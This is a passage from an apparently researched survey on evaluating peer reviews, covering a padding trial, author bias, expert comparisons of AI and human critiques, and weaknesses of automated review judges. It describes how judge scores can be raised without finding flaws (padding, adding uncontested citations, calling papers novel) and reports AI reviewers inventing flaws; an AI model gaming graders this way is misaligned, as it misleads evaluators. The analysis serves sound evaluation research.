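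People may agree slightly less about reviews than about papers. When the researchers applied Cortes and Lawrence's model to ratings of reviews, the personal part had about 1.47 times the variance of the shared part, whereas the two variances were roughly equal for papers. After a correction for leniency, about 40% of the variation in review ratings was common to all the raters. Leniency also varied more, relative to the shared part, than it did among the 2014 paper reviewers.

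### The length trial

The padding experiment mentioned earlier was part of the same study. The researchers picked one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each review that added nothing useful. The originals averaged 268 words and the padded versions 755. They randomly assigned 458 of the outside experts to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. None had seen the reviews before, and the researchers didn't tell them that the experiment was about length.

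The padding was fairly crude. In one published example, it added most of the paper's abstract to the reviewer's summary, reworded with phrases such as "the paper claims to". It also added introductions to the list of weaknesses, such as "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency", and a closing paragraph that repeats the whole review.

Padding raised the average overall score by 0.56 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers also compared each rating of a padded review with each rating of its original. The padded version scored higher in 64% of these comparisons (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%), counting each tie as half a win. If padding made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

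| Criterion | Effect (0.5 means none) | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 7) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Understanding (−2 to 2) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Coverage (−2 to 2) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Substantiation (−2 to 2) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Constructiveness (−2 to 2) | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Coverage probably rose most because the padding restated the reviewers' ratings in prose. Raters had to say whether each review commented on soundness, presentation and contribution. In the original reviews, the reviewers had rated these by choosing options such as "3 good" from a list. The padded versions added sentences such as "I think the soundness, the contribution, and the presentation are all good". A rater looking for a comment on presentation would now find one, although it contained no new information.

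The raters, then, may have answered the coverage question fairly literally. That doesn't explain the substantiation scores, because the padding didn't add support for any argument in the reviews. Scores for understanding may have risen because text taken from an abstract is detailed and specific to the paper, even if the reviewer hasn't understood any of it.

The trial used only ten reviews, and the raters knew their answers would have no consequences. People who had reviewed the paper themselves might have been harder to impress. But experience in overseeing other reviewers didn't clearly protect against the bias. The 124 raters who served as meta-reviewers on other papers raised their scores by 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 for the 334 ordinary reviewers, but the smaller group's result is too imprecise to show a real difference.

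### Authors prefer favourable reviews

Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. This alone doesn't prove bias, because the favourable reviews might really have been better. The researchers therefore compared pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and one rejection, that met three conditions:

- The same author had rated both, and both concerned the same paper. This removes differences between harsh and lenient authors.
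- The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter, which limits the effect of length.
- At least two people other than the authors had rated each review, and their average scores for the two reviews were within one point of each other. Those averages stand in for the reviews' real quality.

In the 418 qualifying pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on the seven-point scale. The effect measure was 0.82, much larger than for padding. The third condition allows the favourable review to be at most one point better by the other raters' scores, so even if it were a full point better in every pair, about 0.4 points of the difference would remain. The other groups of raters also showed no strong tendency to prefer favourable reviews.

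Some of the gap could still reflect the authors' better knowledge of their own paper, since they might recognise that a rejection rested on a misreading the other raters didn't catch. But favourable reviewers misread papers too, and authors have less reason to hold it against them. Of the four criteria, substantiation had the largest gap, at 1.28 points, so authors' opinions on whether a criticism is well supported need particular caution.

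This matters for studies in which authors rate AI feedback on their own papers, such as the survey by Liang and colleagues. A model that reviews as generously as DeepSeek-V3.2 could get high ratings for that alone, and one that writes long reviews could gain a little more. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* raises this concern about Liang and colleagues' study but has no evidence that either bias affected the study's results. Automated judges avoid the authors' conflict of interest but have style biases of their own.

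### Are longer reviews better?

Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, compared the word counts of reviews on Publons, a site where researchers record their reviewing, with citations to the papers reviewed. They allowed for the journal's impact factor, the field, the year, funding, open access and international collaboration. In eight of their nine statistical models, papers with longer reviews had significantly more citations. The models left out reviews shorter than 200 words, after Maddi and Miotti found no link between length and citations among them.

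A revised version, *On The Peer Review Reports* (2024), covers 57,482 papers and sorts the reviews into five groups by length. The link with citations appeared in the two groups with the longest reviews (947 words or more). Only about a tenth of the reviews were that long, and the median length was 302 words.

Maddi and Miotti take the result as a sign that thorough reviewing improves papers. That is plausible, because a reviewer who asks for six changes needs more words than one who asks for two. But reviewers might also write more about papers that already interest them, and such papers would attract citations anyway. The data cover only published papers, mostly with one review each, and reviewers may be more willing to record the reviews they are proud of. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, since they had no correlation with reviewers' scores for the papers NeurIPS accepted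 in 2014.

The padding experiment can be right even if longer reviews are better on average, because the NeurIPS researchers changed the length and kept the criticisms the same. Maddi and Miotti compared reviews as people had written them, so the longer ones probably also differed in content and effort.

Suppose that careful reviewers typically find four faults and write 700 words, while hasty ones find one fault and write 250. Judging a review's quality by its length will then usually give the right answer. If a hasty reviewer adds 450 words of summary, the review still contains only one fault, but anyone judging by length would now think it careful. Length indicates quality only when reviewers write more because they have found more. A conference that rewarded highly rated reviewers would give them a reason to pad their reviews, which they could easily do with a language model.

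Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing AI and human reviews of similar length, as the NeurIPS study did when it tested authors for bias. But if one reviewer writes twice as much because they found twice as many real faults, comparing only reviews of equal length would leave out much of what makes that reviewer better.

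## How do AI critiques compare with those of human experts?

Length matters less when raters judge each criticism separately, because a reviewer then gains nothing by padding the review. Kim and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of this kind in May 2026. In their study, scientists judged the correctness, significance and evidence of both AI and human criticisms.

The researchers chose 82 papers from *Nature* and six of its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. Of the 82, 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in the health sciences. For each paper, the journal had published the reviews and the authors had posted their original manuscript, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers. The 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, rated 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. After rating a paper's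 criticisms, each scientist picked its best and worst human review.

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.0 Pro from Google. Each worked as an agent that could take many steps, open a paper's supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web except for the publishers' sites. Their instructions were to list at most five criticisms, starting with the most significant, and to support each with quotations. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, while the human reviewers, who had no such limit, averaged 8.8.

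### More significant but less often correct

The table shows averages across papers. Significance runs from 0 (better left out) to 2 (significant) and covers only correct criticisms. The evidence column covers only those that were also at least marginally significant.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
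| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models' smaller leads could be due to chance, but all three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

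The top-rated humans were correct more often than any model. GPT-5.2 made up for its mistakes because its correct criticisms more often concerned something important. The raw counts, converted here to shares of each reviewer's criticisms, show this exchange more plainly:

| | Top-rated human | Lowest-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or unclear | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| Correct, but better left out | 15% | 28% | 7% |
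| Correct and marginally significant | 29% | 25% | 21% |
| Correct and significant | 50% | 33% | 59% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were about twice as likely as the top-rated human's to be wrong and half as likely to be trivial. Authors may not mind the errors much, since they can usually recognise a mistaken objection to their own paper. An editor who can't might hold the objection against them.

Part of the explanation may be that serious objections are riskier to make. A reviewer who points out a missing axis label is almost certainly right, but judging that the main result doesn't follow requires understanding the whole analysis.

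The comparison with the top-rated human puts the models at a disadvantage, because the scientists picked the best of up to three human reviews after the fact, while each model wrote only one. The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings in either direction. Since all 82 papers were eventually published, the study can't show how well a model recognises a paper that shouldn't be published.

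### The limit of five criticisms

The prompt probably accounts for some of the models' advantage in significance. Its instructions were to raise "only significant issues", ignore minor or cosmetic ones, and write nothing if the models found no significant problem. Journals don't normally tell human reviewers to leave out small corrections.

Suppose a reviewer finds three serious faults and six small ones in the paper on the reading program. If the reviewer lists all nine, a third of the criticisms are significant. Leaving out the small ones raises that share to 100%, but the reviewer understands the paper no better and the authors miss six useful corrections.

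Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter standard for the models, and average the results by paper so that long reviews don't dominate. But this averaging doesn't restore the minor points the models left out. The prompt also helps explain the evidence scores, since it required quotations and a comment of five to seven sentences on each.

The top-rated humans made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did (544 compared with 259, counting a criticism twice if two scientists rated it). This may be why the scientists were less impressed by the AI reviews as a whole. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the top-rated human's in only 48.6% of cases. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were 32.1% and 30.3%.

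The limit may not explain everything. When the researchers later raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen, it made 7.4 per paper instead of 3.6, and an automated judge approved 95% of them, compared with 94% before. If the judge was right, GPT-5.4 apparently had more good criticisms to offer.

### How much depends on significance

The models' lead depends heavily on significance, the test the scientists agreed on least. Pairs of scientists gave the same answer about significance in about 60% of cases, compared with more than 85% for correctness and for evidence.

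Random disagreement largely averages out over hundreds of criticisms, so it doesn't undo the result. But the size of GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated humans depends on how much weight significance gets. If a criticism only had to be correct, well evidenced and at least marginally significant, the raw counts would put GPT-5.2 at 78.1%, the top-rated humans at 73.5% and Gemini 3.0 Pro at 70.7%. GPT-5.2's lead would shrink from 11 points to about 5, and Gemini would fall behind the humans. The top-rated human is the better choice for anyone who cares mostly about correctness.

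Low agreement among experts also makes one expert's rating of a criticism's significance unreliable. An editor who asked two experts which of a model's five criticisms mattered could easily get different answers.

The scientists agreed more about which AI criticisms were wrong (a kappa of 0.47) than about which human ones were (0.12). This is partly because the human reviewers made fewer mistakes, which lowers kappa. The models also had to state a claim and quote the passage it concerned, which may have helped the raters agree by giving them something definite to check.

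### Do AI and human reviewers find the same faults?

Kim and colleagues treated two criticisms of a paper as the same if they shared a target and an objection. They first tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of criticisms with known answers, and it was right 92.7% of the time. They then had it compare about 65,000 pairs and corrected the results for its estimated error rate.

When criticisms from two different AI reviewers were paired, 20.9% of the pairs matched, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Part of this sixfold gap arises because the AI reviews contained about half as many criticisms as the human ones, which leaves about a quarter as many pairs. For example, two reviewers who share two criticisms match in 12.5% of pairs if they make four criticisms each (2 of 16), but in only 2.5% if they make nine each (2 of 81). The AI rate would therefore be roughly four times the human rate even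 if two AI reviewers shared no more criticisms than two humans did.

Two AI reviews with about four criticisms each have about 16 possible pairs of criticisms, so a match rate of 20.9% means three or four matches. This suggests that the second model mostly repeated the first. Between human reviewers, only 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in the other's review.

AI and human reviewers often looked at the same parts of a paper but objected to different things. For example, one reviewer of a study on a reading program might complain that the significance test ignores schools, while another might complain that the paper gives no confidence interval for the same test.

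| Share of human criticisms with a match | Same target | Same target and objection |
|---|---|---|
| In another human's review | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| In one AI review | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| In any of three AI reviews | 83.0% | 46.3% |

Together, the three AI reviewers criticised most of the places that humans criticised but raised slightly less than half of the humans' objections. The limit of five criticisms per review contributed to this, since the three AI reviews of a paper contained about 13 criticisms in total, while the human reviews contained about 25. The AI reviewers did better on the human criticisms that had passed all three tests, matching 59.2% of them.

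The human reviewers did not raise about a quarter (26.0%) of the AI criticisms. Of these, 81.8% were correct, about the same share as for the rest, but they were less often highly significant (57.6% compared with 63.5%). An AI reviewer can therefore add valid points that the humans missed. A second and third AI reviewer mostly repeat the first.

### What the scientists complained about and praised

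The scientists could also comment freely on the reviews. The researchers sorted 260 of these comments into 16 weaknesses of the AI reviews, and 132 into six strengths. Because the comments were optional, the counts reflect what the scientists chose to mention, not how often each weakness occurred.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the models lacked knowledge of a field's norms. In the CERN paper, for example, physicists fitted a curve to their data with several parameters fixed at values from simulations, and GPT-5.2 criticized them for not listing those values. The values were missing, but GPT-5.2 overstated how serious this was, at least by the field's own standards, since CERN releases such material only in exceptional cases.

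Another 46 comments concerned excessive demands. GPT-5.2 wrote that a spectroscopy paper should include a complete recipe for fitting its measurements, or scripts that would regenerate the fits. The expert found this harsh because the authors had shared their data and averaged repeated measurements, and asked, "What else could authors do?" They could arguably have shared the scripts, since noisy measurements don't prevent that. Some of the experts' complaints may therefore reflect their field's habits as much as the model's faults.

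In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that the AI reviews had criticized a paper for omitting something it contained, as with the air-pollution projections. Gemini 3.0 Pro's review criticized a paper on a powerful MRI scanner for not describing its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, but not under a separate subheading. The scientists also complained that the three AI reviews repeated one another (28 comments) and that some were vague or wordy and recommended nothing concrete (24 comments).

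The models' criticism of statistics and methods earned the most praise, with 45 comments. The models noticed, for instance, when authors wrongly treated data points as independent, the same fault as in the reading program. Another 28 comments praised them for reading the authors' code. In a paper on using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared the main formula with the algorithm and the code, and found that a reader couldn't tell how the method treated electrons of opposite spin. The expert was impressed and admitted that they rarely check code because it takes too long.

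### What authors and reviewers thought at AAAI-26

At the AAAI-26 conference, Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members about the AI reviews instead of having experts check each criticism. Respondents rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and the survey received 5,834 responses.

The AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). But respondents rated the AI reviews as more prone to overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Among reviewers and committee members, 49.4% thought that the AI review had overlooked something a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

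These results agree with those of the *Nature*-family study on correctness, since the AI reviewers in both found real problems but also made more mistakes. The two studies had opposite results on minor issues, probably because of the instructions. The AAAI-26 system searched each paper for faults in five stages, including one for presentation, and then produced a detailed list of weaknesses. GPT-5.2 and the other models in the *Nature*-family study were instructed to omit minor points.

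The survey is probably somewhat biased toward the AI reviews. They contained no scores or recommendations, and authors tend to give lower ratings to reviews that recommend rejecting their paper. The AI reviews' advantage was indeed larger among authors than among reviewers and committee members. The mix of respondents also differed, with authors giving 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

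### When is AI criticism generic?

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues reported generic criticism in AI reviews, but most of it came from one model (*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, August 2026). They had GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 31 published in *Nature Communications*, then searched the ICLR reviews for phrases that would suit almost any machine-learning paper. A typical example from Llama was that a paper "could benefit from a more comprehensive analysis of hyperparameter sensitivity", meaning how far the results depend on settings chosen before training.

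| Reviewer | Average length in words | Share of reviews containing each stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,893 | 18% to 74%, depending on the phrase |
| Qwen3-VL | 2,579 | 4% to 48% |
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 0% to 16% |
| Human reviewers | 454 | at most 7% |

All three models had the same instructions, including one to avoid generic remarks, so the differences between them must come from the models themselves. Every model's reviews are longer than a human reviewer's, which gives it more opportunities to use stock phrases, but length can't explain Llama's results, since GPT-5 wrote far more than Llama and used the phrases least. Searching for stock phrases is a crude test, however, because a reviewer can have a good reason to raise a common point, such as computational cost.

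GPT-5's reviews of the ICLR papers covered 52% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those the others raised. But GPT-5 made far more points. When Fichtl and colleagues cut each review down to the number of weaknesses a human reviewer typically raises, GPT-5 did about as well as a human. That agrees with the *Nature*-family study, in which one AI review matched 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms and another human's review matched 25.8%. GPT-5 was also better at finding serious concerns than minor ones. Across both venues, it matched 46% of the concerns that another model classed as essential and 12% of those classed as minor.

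GPT-5 proposed an action for every weakness, whereas human reviewers did so for 69%. Its proposals were also more demanding. New experiments or analyses made up 61% of them, compared with 36% of the proposals from human reviewers, who more often wanted a clarification or a change to the text. This is consistent with the scientists' complaints about excessive demands. Yet GPT-5 gave the ICLR papers an average score of 6.8, above the human average of 4.3, so a model that makes many demands doesn't necessarily give a paper a low score.

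### The same model with another prompt

Prompting can greatly change a model's reviews. When Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review ICLR papers, it referred to a numbered figure, table, section or equation 113 times per review. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reviewing behaviour, found about 2.5 such references per review when the same version of GPT-5 reviewed ICLR and NeurIPS papers. The human averages in the two studies were 1.3 and 2.3, so different counting methods can't explain the gap. It probably arose because Fichtl and colleagues told GPT-5 to cite sections, figures or tables as evidence and had it write each part of the review separately.

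Measuring specificity by counting references would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The count also doesn't show whether the referenced figures support the criticism.

Żurawicki and colleagues tested five models with single prompts and no tools, to imitate a lazy reviewer. They report that the models often missed weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. But human reviewers also miss weaknesses that other reviewers note. In the *Nature*-family study, about three quarters of one human reviewer's criticisms didn't appear in another's review.

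Tools matter as well as prompts. GPT-5.2 could use the authors' code to support its objection to the electron paper, and the AAAI-26 system could search for earlier work. Fichtl and colleagues turned off web search so that the models couldn't find the original reviews, and gave them at most five figures per paper. These restrictions make the test fairer but make it harder for a model to check whether a paper's ideas are new, so the results may understate what an AI reviewer with tools can do.

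### Procedures or ideas

The September 2026 study by Yang and colleagues suggests that AI and human reviewers also concentrate on different kinds of faults. They compared 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions with one review of each paper by Google's Gemma 3. Gemma 3 differed from the human reviewers in the same ways across the full set as in a sample of 600 papers. A smaller share of the weaknesses it listed concerned a paper's ideas, contribution or limitations, and a smaller share of its questions pointed towards a specific revision. It focused more on procedures and asked more questions that required authors to connect several parts of their study.

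These differences were similar for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers. Most of them also appeared when the researchers replaced Gemma 3 with another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, so they are probably not specific to Gemma 3, although neither model was among the strongest available in 2026.

The lower share of advice on revision and Fichtl and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 always proposed an action can both be true, because Fichtl and colleagues looked at the weaknesses in a review and Yang and colleagues looked at the questions. A model can suggest a remedy for every weakness and still ask questions that only call for an explanation.

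The high significance scores in the *Nature*-family study are also compatible with this, because the scientists judged how much each criticism mattered, whatever its subject, and a procedural fault can be decisive.

### Newer models and the appendix

The models in the *Nature*-family study date from late 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but as of December 2026 no study appears to have had experts rate their criticisms one by one. The best evidence about the newer models is about where in a paper they look for faults.

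In November 2026, *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang) tested GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other recent models on 800 papers from four conferences. The prompt named the conference and asked for a review in its style, much as a busy reviewer might. A model then identified which section of the paper each weakness raised in the reviews came from.

In AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62.0% of the weaknesses drew at least partly on the appendix, the supplementary material at the end of a paper, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. GPT-5, tested in the same way as the newer models, stayed below 30%. Ghosh and colleagues found that human reviewers concentrated on the first five pages, where authors explain their goals and main idea. The models almost never criticised the opening pages. They focused on results and fine statistical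 details, and often asked for more experiments. Yang and colleagues found a similar preference for procedures in Gemma 3, a much older model.

The 62.0% figure includes every weakness with any support in the appendix, even if the main text also supported it. Only 14.2% of the weaknesses came from the appendix alone, compared with 4.4% for human reviewers. Ghosh and colleagues also chose only papers with long appendices (at least 15 pages for the AI reviews and 10 for the human ones), so the share would probably be lower for typical papers.

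A criticism of material in the appendix can also be substantive. Authors often put proofs and experimental details there, and an error in a proof can invalidate the main theorem. The scientists in the *Nature*-family study praised models for checking material that human reviewers skip. It would count against the newer models if they habitually treated a small gap in an optional experiment as seriously as a flaw in the main argument. Counting where their criticisms fall in a paper can't show whether they do this, because it doesn't measure how significant each criticism is.

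The same study found that the share of weaknesses in human reviews that related to the appendix rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are passing on criticisms from language models, which is plausible given the timing. They also cite an estimate that about a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-generated. Fichtl and colleagues used the ICLR 2026 reviews as their human standard for that conference, so some of the agreement they measured may have been between language models.

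## Can automated judges tell substance from polish?

Expert ratings like those in the *Nature*-family study take hundreds of hours, and developers release newer models within months. Researchers who want faster and cheaper ratings use automated judges instead. Those ratings are useful only if the judge scores what a reviewer found in the paper rather than how well the review reads.

### How PRISM measures depth

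*PRISM*, the benchmark that scores comments for constructiveness, also scores whole reviews for depth, which it defines as how well reviewers support their judgements with evidence. A judge asked for one overall rating might confuse fluency with rigour. In this benchmark the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, therefore only sorts the statements in a review, and a formula turns the results into a score:

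1. The judge splits the summary, strengths and weaknesses into single statements and labels each as a claim or a premise, meaning a statement that supports a claim.
2. It grades each premise 0 if it is vague, 1 if it refers to the paper itself and 2 if it refers to other scientific literature.
3. The premise ratio R is the number of premises divided by the number of statements. The grounding score S is the average grade of the premises divided by 2, the highest grade.
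4. Depth is the harmonic mean of the two, 2RS / (R + S).

Suppose four of a review's ten statements are premises, so R is 0.4. Two of the premises cite earlier studies and two refer to the paper, so their average grade is 1.5 and S is 0.75. Depth is then 2 × 0.4 × 0.75 / (0.4 + 0.75), or about 0.52.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If only one of a review's 20 statements were a premise, and that premise had a perfect grade, R would be 0.05 and S would be 1. Their ordinary average would be 0.53, but the review's depth, which is their harmonic mean, would be 0.10.

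On 600 machine-learning papers, human reviews averaged 0.493 for depth. Two AI reviewing systems, CycleReviewer and DeepReview, came close with 0.483 and 0.481, and three others scored between 0.339 and 0.397. Grounding was similar for all of them (0.43 to 0.48), so the differences in depth came mainly from the premise ratio, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.61.

### Raising the score without finding a flaw

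The depth formula doesn't depend on whether the premises are true or whether the claims they support matter. Suppose the reviewer in the example adds five sentences that each cite a study to support something nobody disputes, such as the importance of early reading. Nine of the 15 statements are now premises, so R rises to 0.6 and S to 0.89. Depth rises from 0.52 to 0.72, although the review contains no new criticism.

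The formula can also undervalue a decisive objection. The short review of the reading program used averages from a table in the paper to show that the paper's main result wasn't significant. Premises drawn from the paper get a grade of 1, so S would be 0.5. Even if every statement in the review were a premise, its depth couldn't exceed 0.67.

Other results from the benchmark show that a reviewer can score low on depth and still be accurate and find many flaws. The judge separately checked each alleged flaw against the paper and rejected about 16% of CycleReviewer's flaws as invented, but only about 4% of those from another system, Reviewer2, whose depth score was much lower (0.363). Reviewer2 also apparently found the most critical flaws. It found 64% of those in a pool that the judge had accepted from human and AI reviews, while human reviewers found 31%.

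The benchmark's novelty score has a similar weakness. For each remark about a paper's novelty, the judge looks for support in earlier literature. A system called SEA scored 0.854, above the human average of 0.802, but it called the work novel in 83% of its remarks, compared with 62% for human reviewers. It is easier to support a claim that work is novel, because the search only has to find nothing similar, while a claim that it isn't novel requires a specific earlier paper. A reviewer could therefore raise this score by calling more papers novel.

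To check the judge, 15 senior researchers repeated its work on 25 papers. Their agreement with it, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.465 on the grades for premises and 0.330 on the severity of flaws. The benchmark's developers emphasise that the judge was within one level of the researchers in 98% of cases for premises and 100% for severity. But premises have only three grades and severity, as they describe it, has only two, so the judge had little or no room to miss by more than one level.

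The judge, Gemini, agreed with the researchers 78.2% of the time on whether a flaw was real, and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.88. If the researchers accepted 78.2% of the flaws, a judge that accepted every flaw would get the same two figures. Gemini did reject some flaws, but we can't tell from these figures whether it rejected the right ones.

### The same review in different words

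In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording affects automated scores. They used 674 human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers and 4,044 rewrites by language models, six per review. The rewrites keep the reviewer's judgements, arguments and recommendations but change the wording and style. A measure of substance should therefore give a review and its rewrites about the same score.

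The researchers tested 29 measures from four earlier projects (ReviewEval, REMOR, RottenReviews and ScholarPeer), excluding any intended to assess style. GPT-5-mini applied each measure using its original instructions. Rewriting systematically shifted the scores on 23 measures, and the other six passed a stability test.

For each measure, the researchers subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. They then applied two statistical tests to the differences:

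- **The paired test** (Wilcoxon's signed-rank test) looks for a systematic shift. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. If wording had no effect, the two should roughly balance.
- **The equivalence test** looks for positive evidence of stability, because a study can miss a shift that exists. It starts from the assumption that the average shift is at least as large as a chosen bound, in one direction or the other. A measure counts as stable only if the data rule this out.

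The bound was 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences. Because they tested 29 measures, the researchers required p-values below 0.05 / 29, or about 0.0017. Two of ReviewEval's measures show how the tests work:

| | Overall depth | Actionability score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.149 | 0.058 |
| Bound | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Average shift after rewriting | +0.058 | +0.001 |
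| Paired test | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.91 |
| Equivalence test | p = 1.00 | p < 0.0001 |
| Result | Shifted | Stable |

The overall depth score rose by about twice its bound, so the paired test detected a shift and the equivalence test couldn't rule out a large one. The actionability score rose by less than a tenth of its bound. The paired test detected no shift, and the equivalence test showed that any real shift was very probably smaller than 0.012.

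The stable measures mostly concern things a judge can point to, such as the number of insights in a review or its comments on methods. Measures of broad impressions, such as depth, fairness and overall quality, all shifted. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest breaking such qualities into more concrete parts, but that doesn't always help, since REMOR's measures of examples and of suggestions are fairly concrete and both shifted.

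When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, 24 of the 29 measures kept their classification, but the five that changed included all three of REMOR's stable measures. Only ReviewEval's actionability score and its two counts of insights were stable with both judges.

Rewriting reviews to polish them raised RottenReviews' comprehensiveness score by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 5, but lowered ScholarPeer's score for analytical depth by 1.19 on a scale from 1 to 10. ScholarPeer's judge compares each review with a human-written one, and the researchers suspect that the rewrites lost points because they sounded less like the human-written one.

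Shifts of this kind matter most when researchers use automated scores to detect small differences. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) used AI to assess 4,244 reviews from two conferences with different policies on publishing reviews. Reviews from ICLR 2023 scored about 6.5% higher on correctness and 2.2% higher on completeness than those from NeurIPS 2022. The study's measures were not among the 29, so nobody knows how rewriting affects them, but the 2.2% difference is small enough that differences in the layout of the review forms might explain it.

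### How far the rewriting test can be trusted

A rewrite might deserve a different score because authors may find clearly worded suggestions easier to follow, and a more polite review may be more constructive. The higher scores for comprehensiveness are harder to justify this way, because a faithful rewrite covers the same ground as the original. Three graduate students checked 50 pairs of original and rewritten reviews, with two students rating each pair. Their average ratings for faithfulness were 4.28, 4.28 and 4.96 out of 5, and in 94% of their judgements the two versions would give authors essentially the same feedback. The rewrites may still have changed the content slightly.

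The bound is also a convention. Researchers often call 0.2 standard deviations a small effect, and Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that another choice could change which measures count as stable. Because the bound grows with the spread of the differences, the test is easier to pass when a measure is more erratic. REMOR's "criticism" score rose by 0.017 and its "example" score by 0.018, both on a scale from 0 to 1, but only the first counted as stable, because its bound was 0.033 and the second's was 0.022. RottenReviews' measure of relevance failed because of a shift of 0.012 on a five-point scale, which nobody would notice in practice.

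Even the stable measures hold steady only on average. When reviews were reworded, the changes in REMOR's "criticism" score had a standard deviation of 0.166, so an individual review's score often moved up or down by that much. Some of this may be randomness in the judge, which would also appear if it scored the same text twice. Either way, such a measure is safer for comparing hundreds of reviews than for choosing between two.

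The six rewrites of each review aren't independent evidence, so the p-values overstate how certain the results are. The researchers recognise this and put more weight on the pattern across measures than on any single result. That pattern is convincing because many of the shifts are several times larger than their bounds.

A judge that gave every review the same score would pass the rewriting test, so passing doesn't show that a judge recognises good criticism. To find out whether a judge's scores are right, researchers have to compare them with experts' scores.

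### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes such a comparison, using the dataset of expert-rated critiques of philosophical and other conceptual arguments. The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model. One set of test critiques included 100 that the expert considered almost worthless, with scores of 0.1 or less out of 1:

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
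|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages amount to about 17 model-written critiques and four human-written ones. The untrained judge was more likely to overrate model-written critiques, but it scored both groups far too high. It scored the model-written critiques only 0.10 higher on average than the human-written ones, and it overrated even the human-written ones by at least 0.5.

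The researchers then trained the judge on the experts' scores. They had it answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, and averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, if it gave 8 a probability of 70% and 7 a probability of 30%, the score was 7.7. Training moved these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's score, so small errors were penalised less than large ones. This method needs no written explanations, which take experts much longer to produce than scores.

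To measure improvement, the researchers compared every pair of critiques of the same position. If a judge ranks a pair in the same order as the expert, its error for that pair is zero. Otherwise, the error is the difference between the expert's two scores. The main rater gave the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 and 1, so reversing them would give an error of 1, while reversing critiques scored 0.30 and 0.35 would give an error of only 0.05.

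When Cooper and colleagues tested models this way in 2025, random scores had an average error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

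Training on expert scores helped more. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the error fell each time, closing about half the gap between the untrained judge and Claude Opus 4.8. In one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and then to 0.053 with longer training. Uniformly lower scores can't explain the improvement, because they would leave the order of the critiques unchanged.

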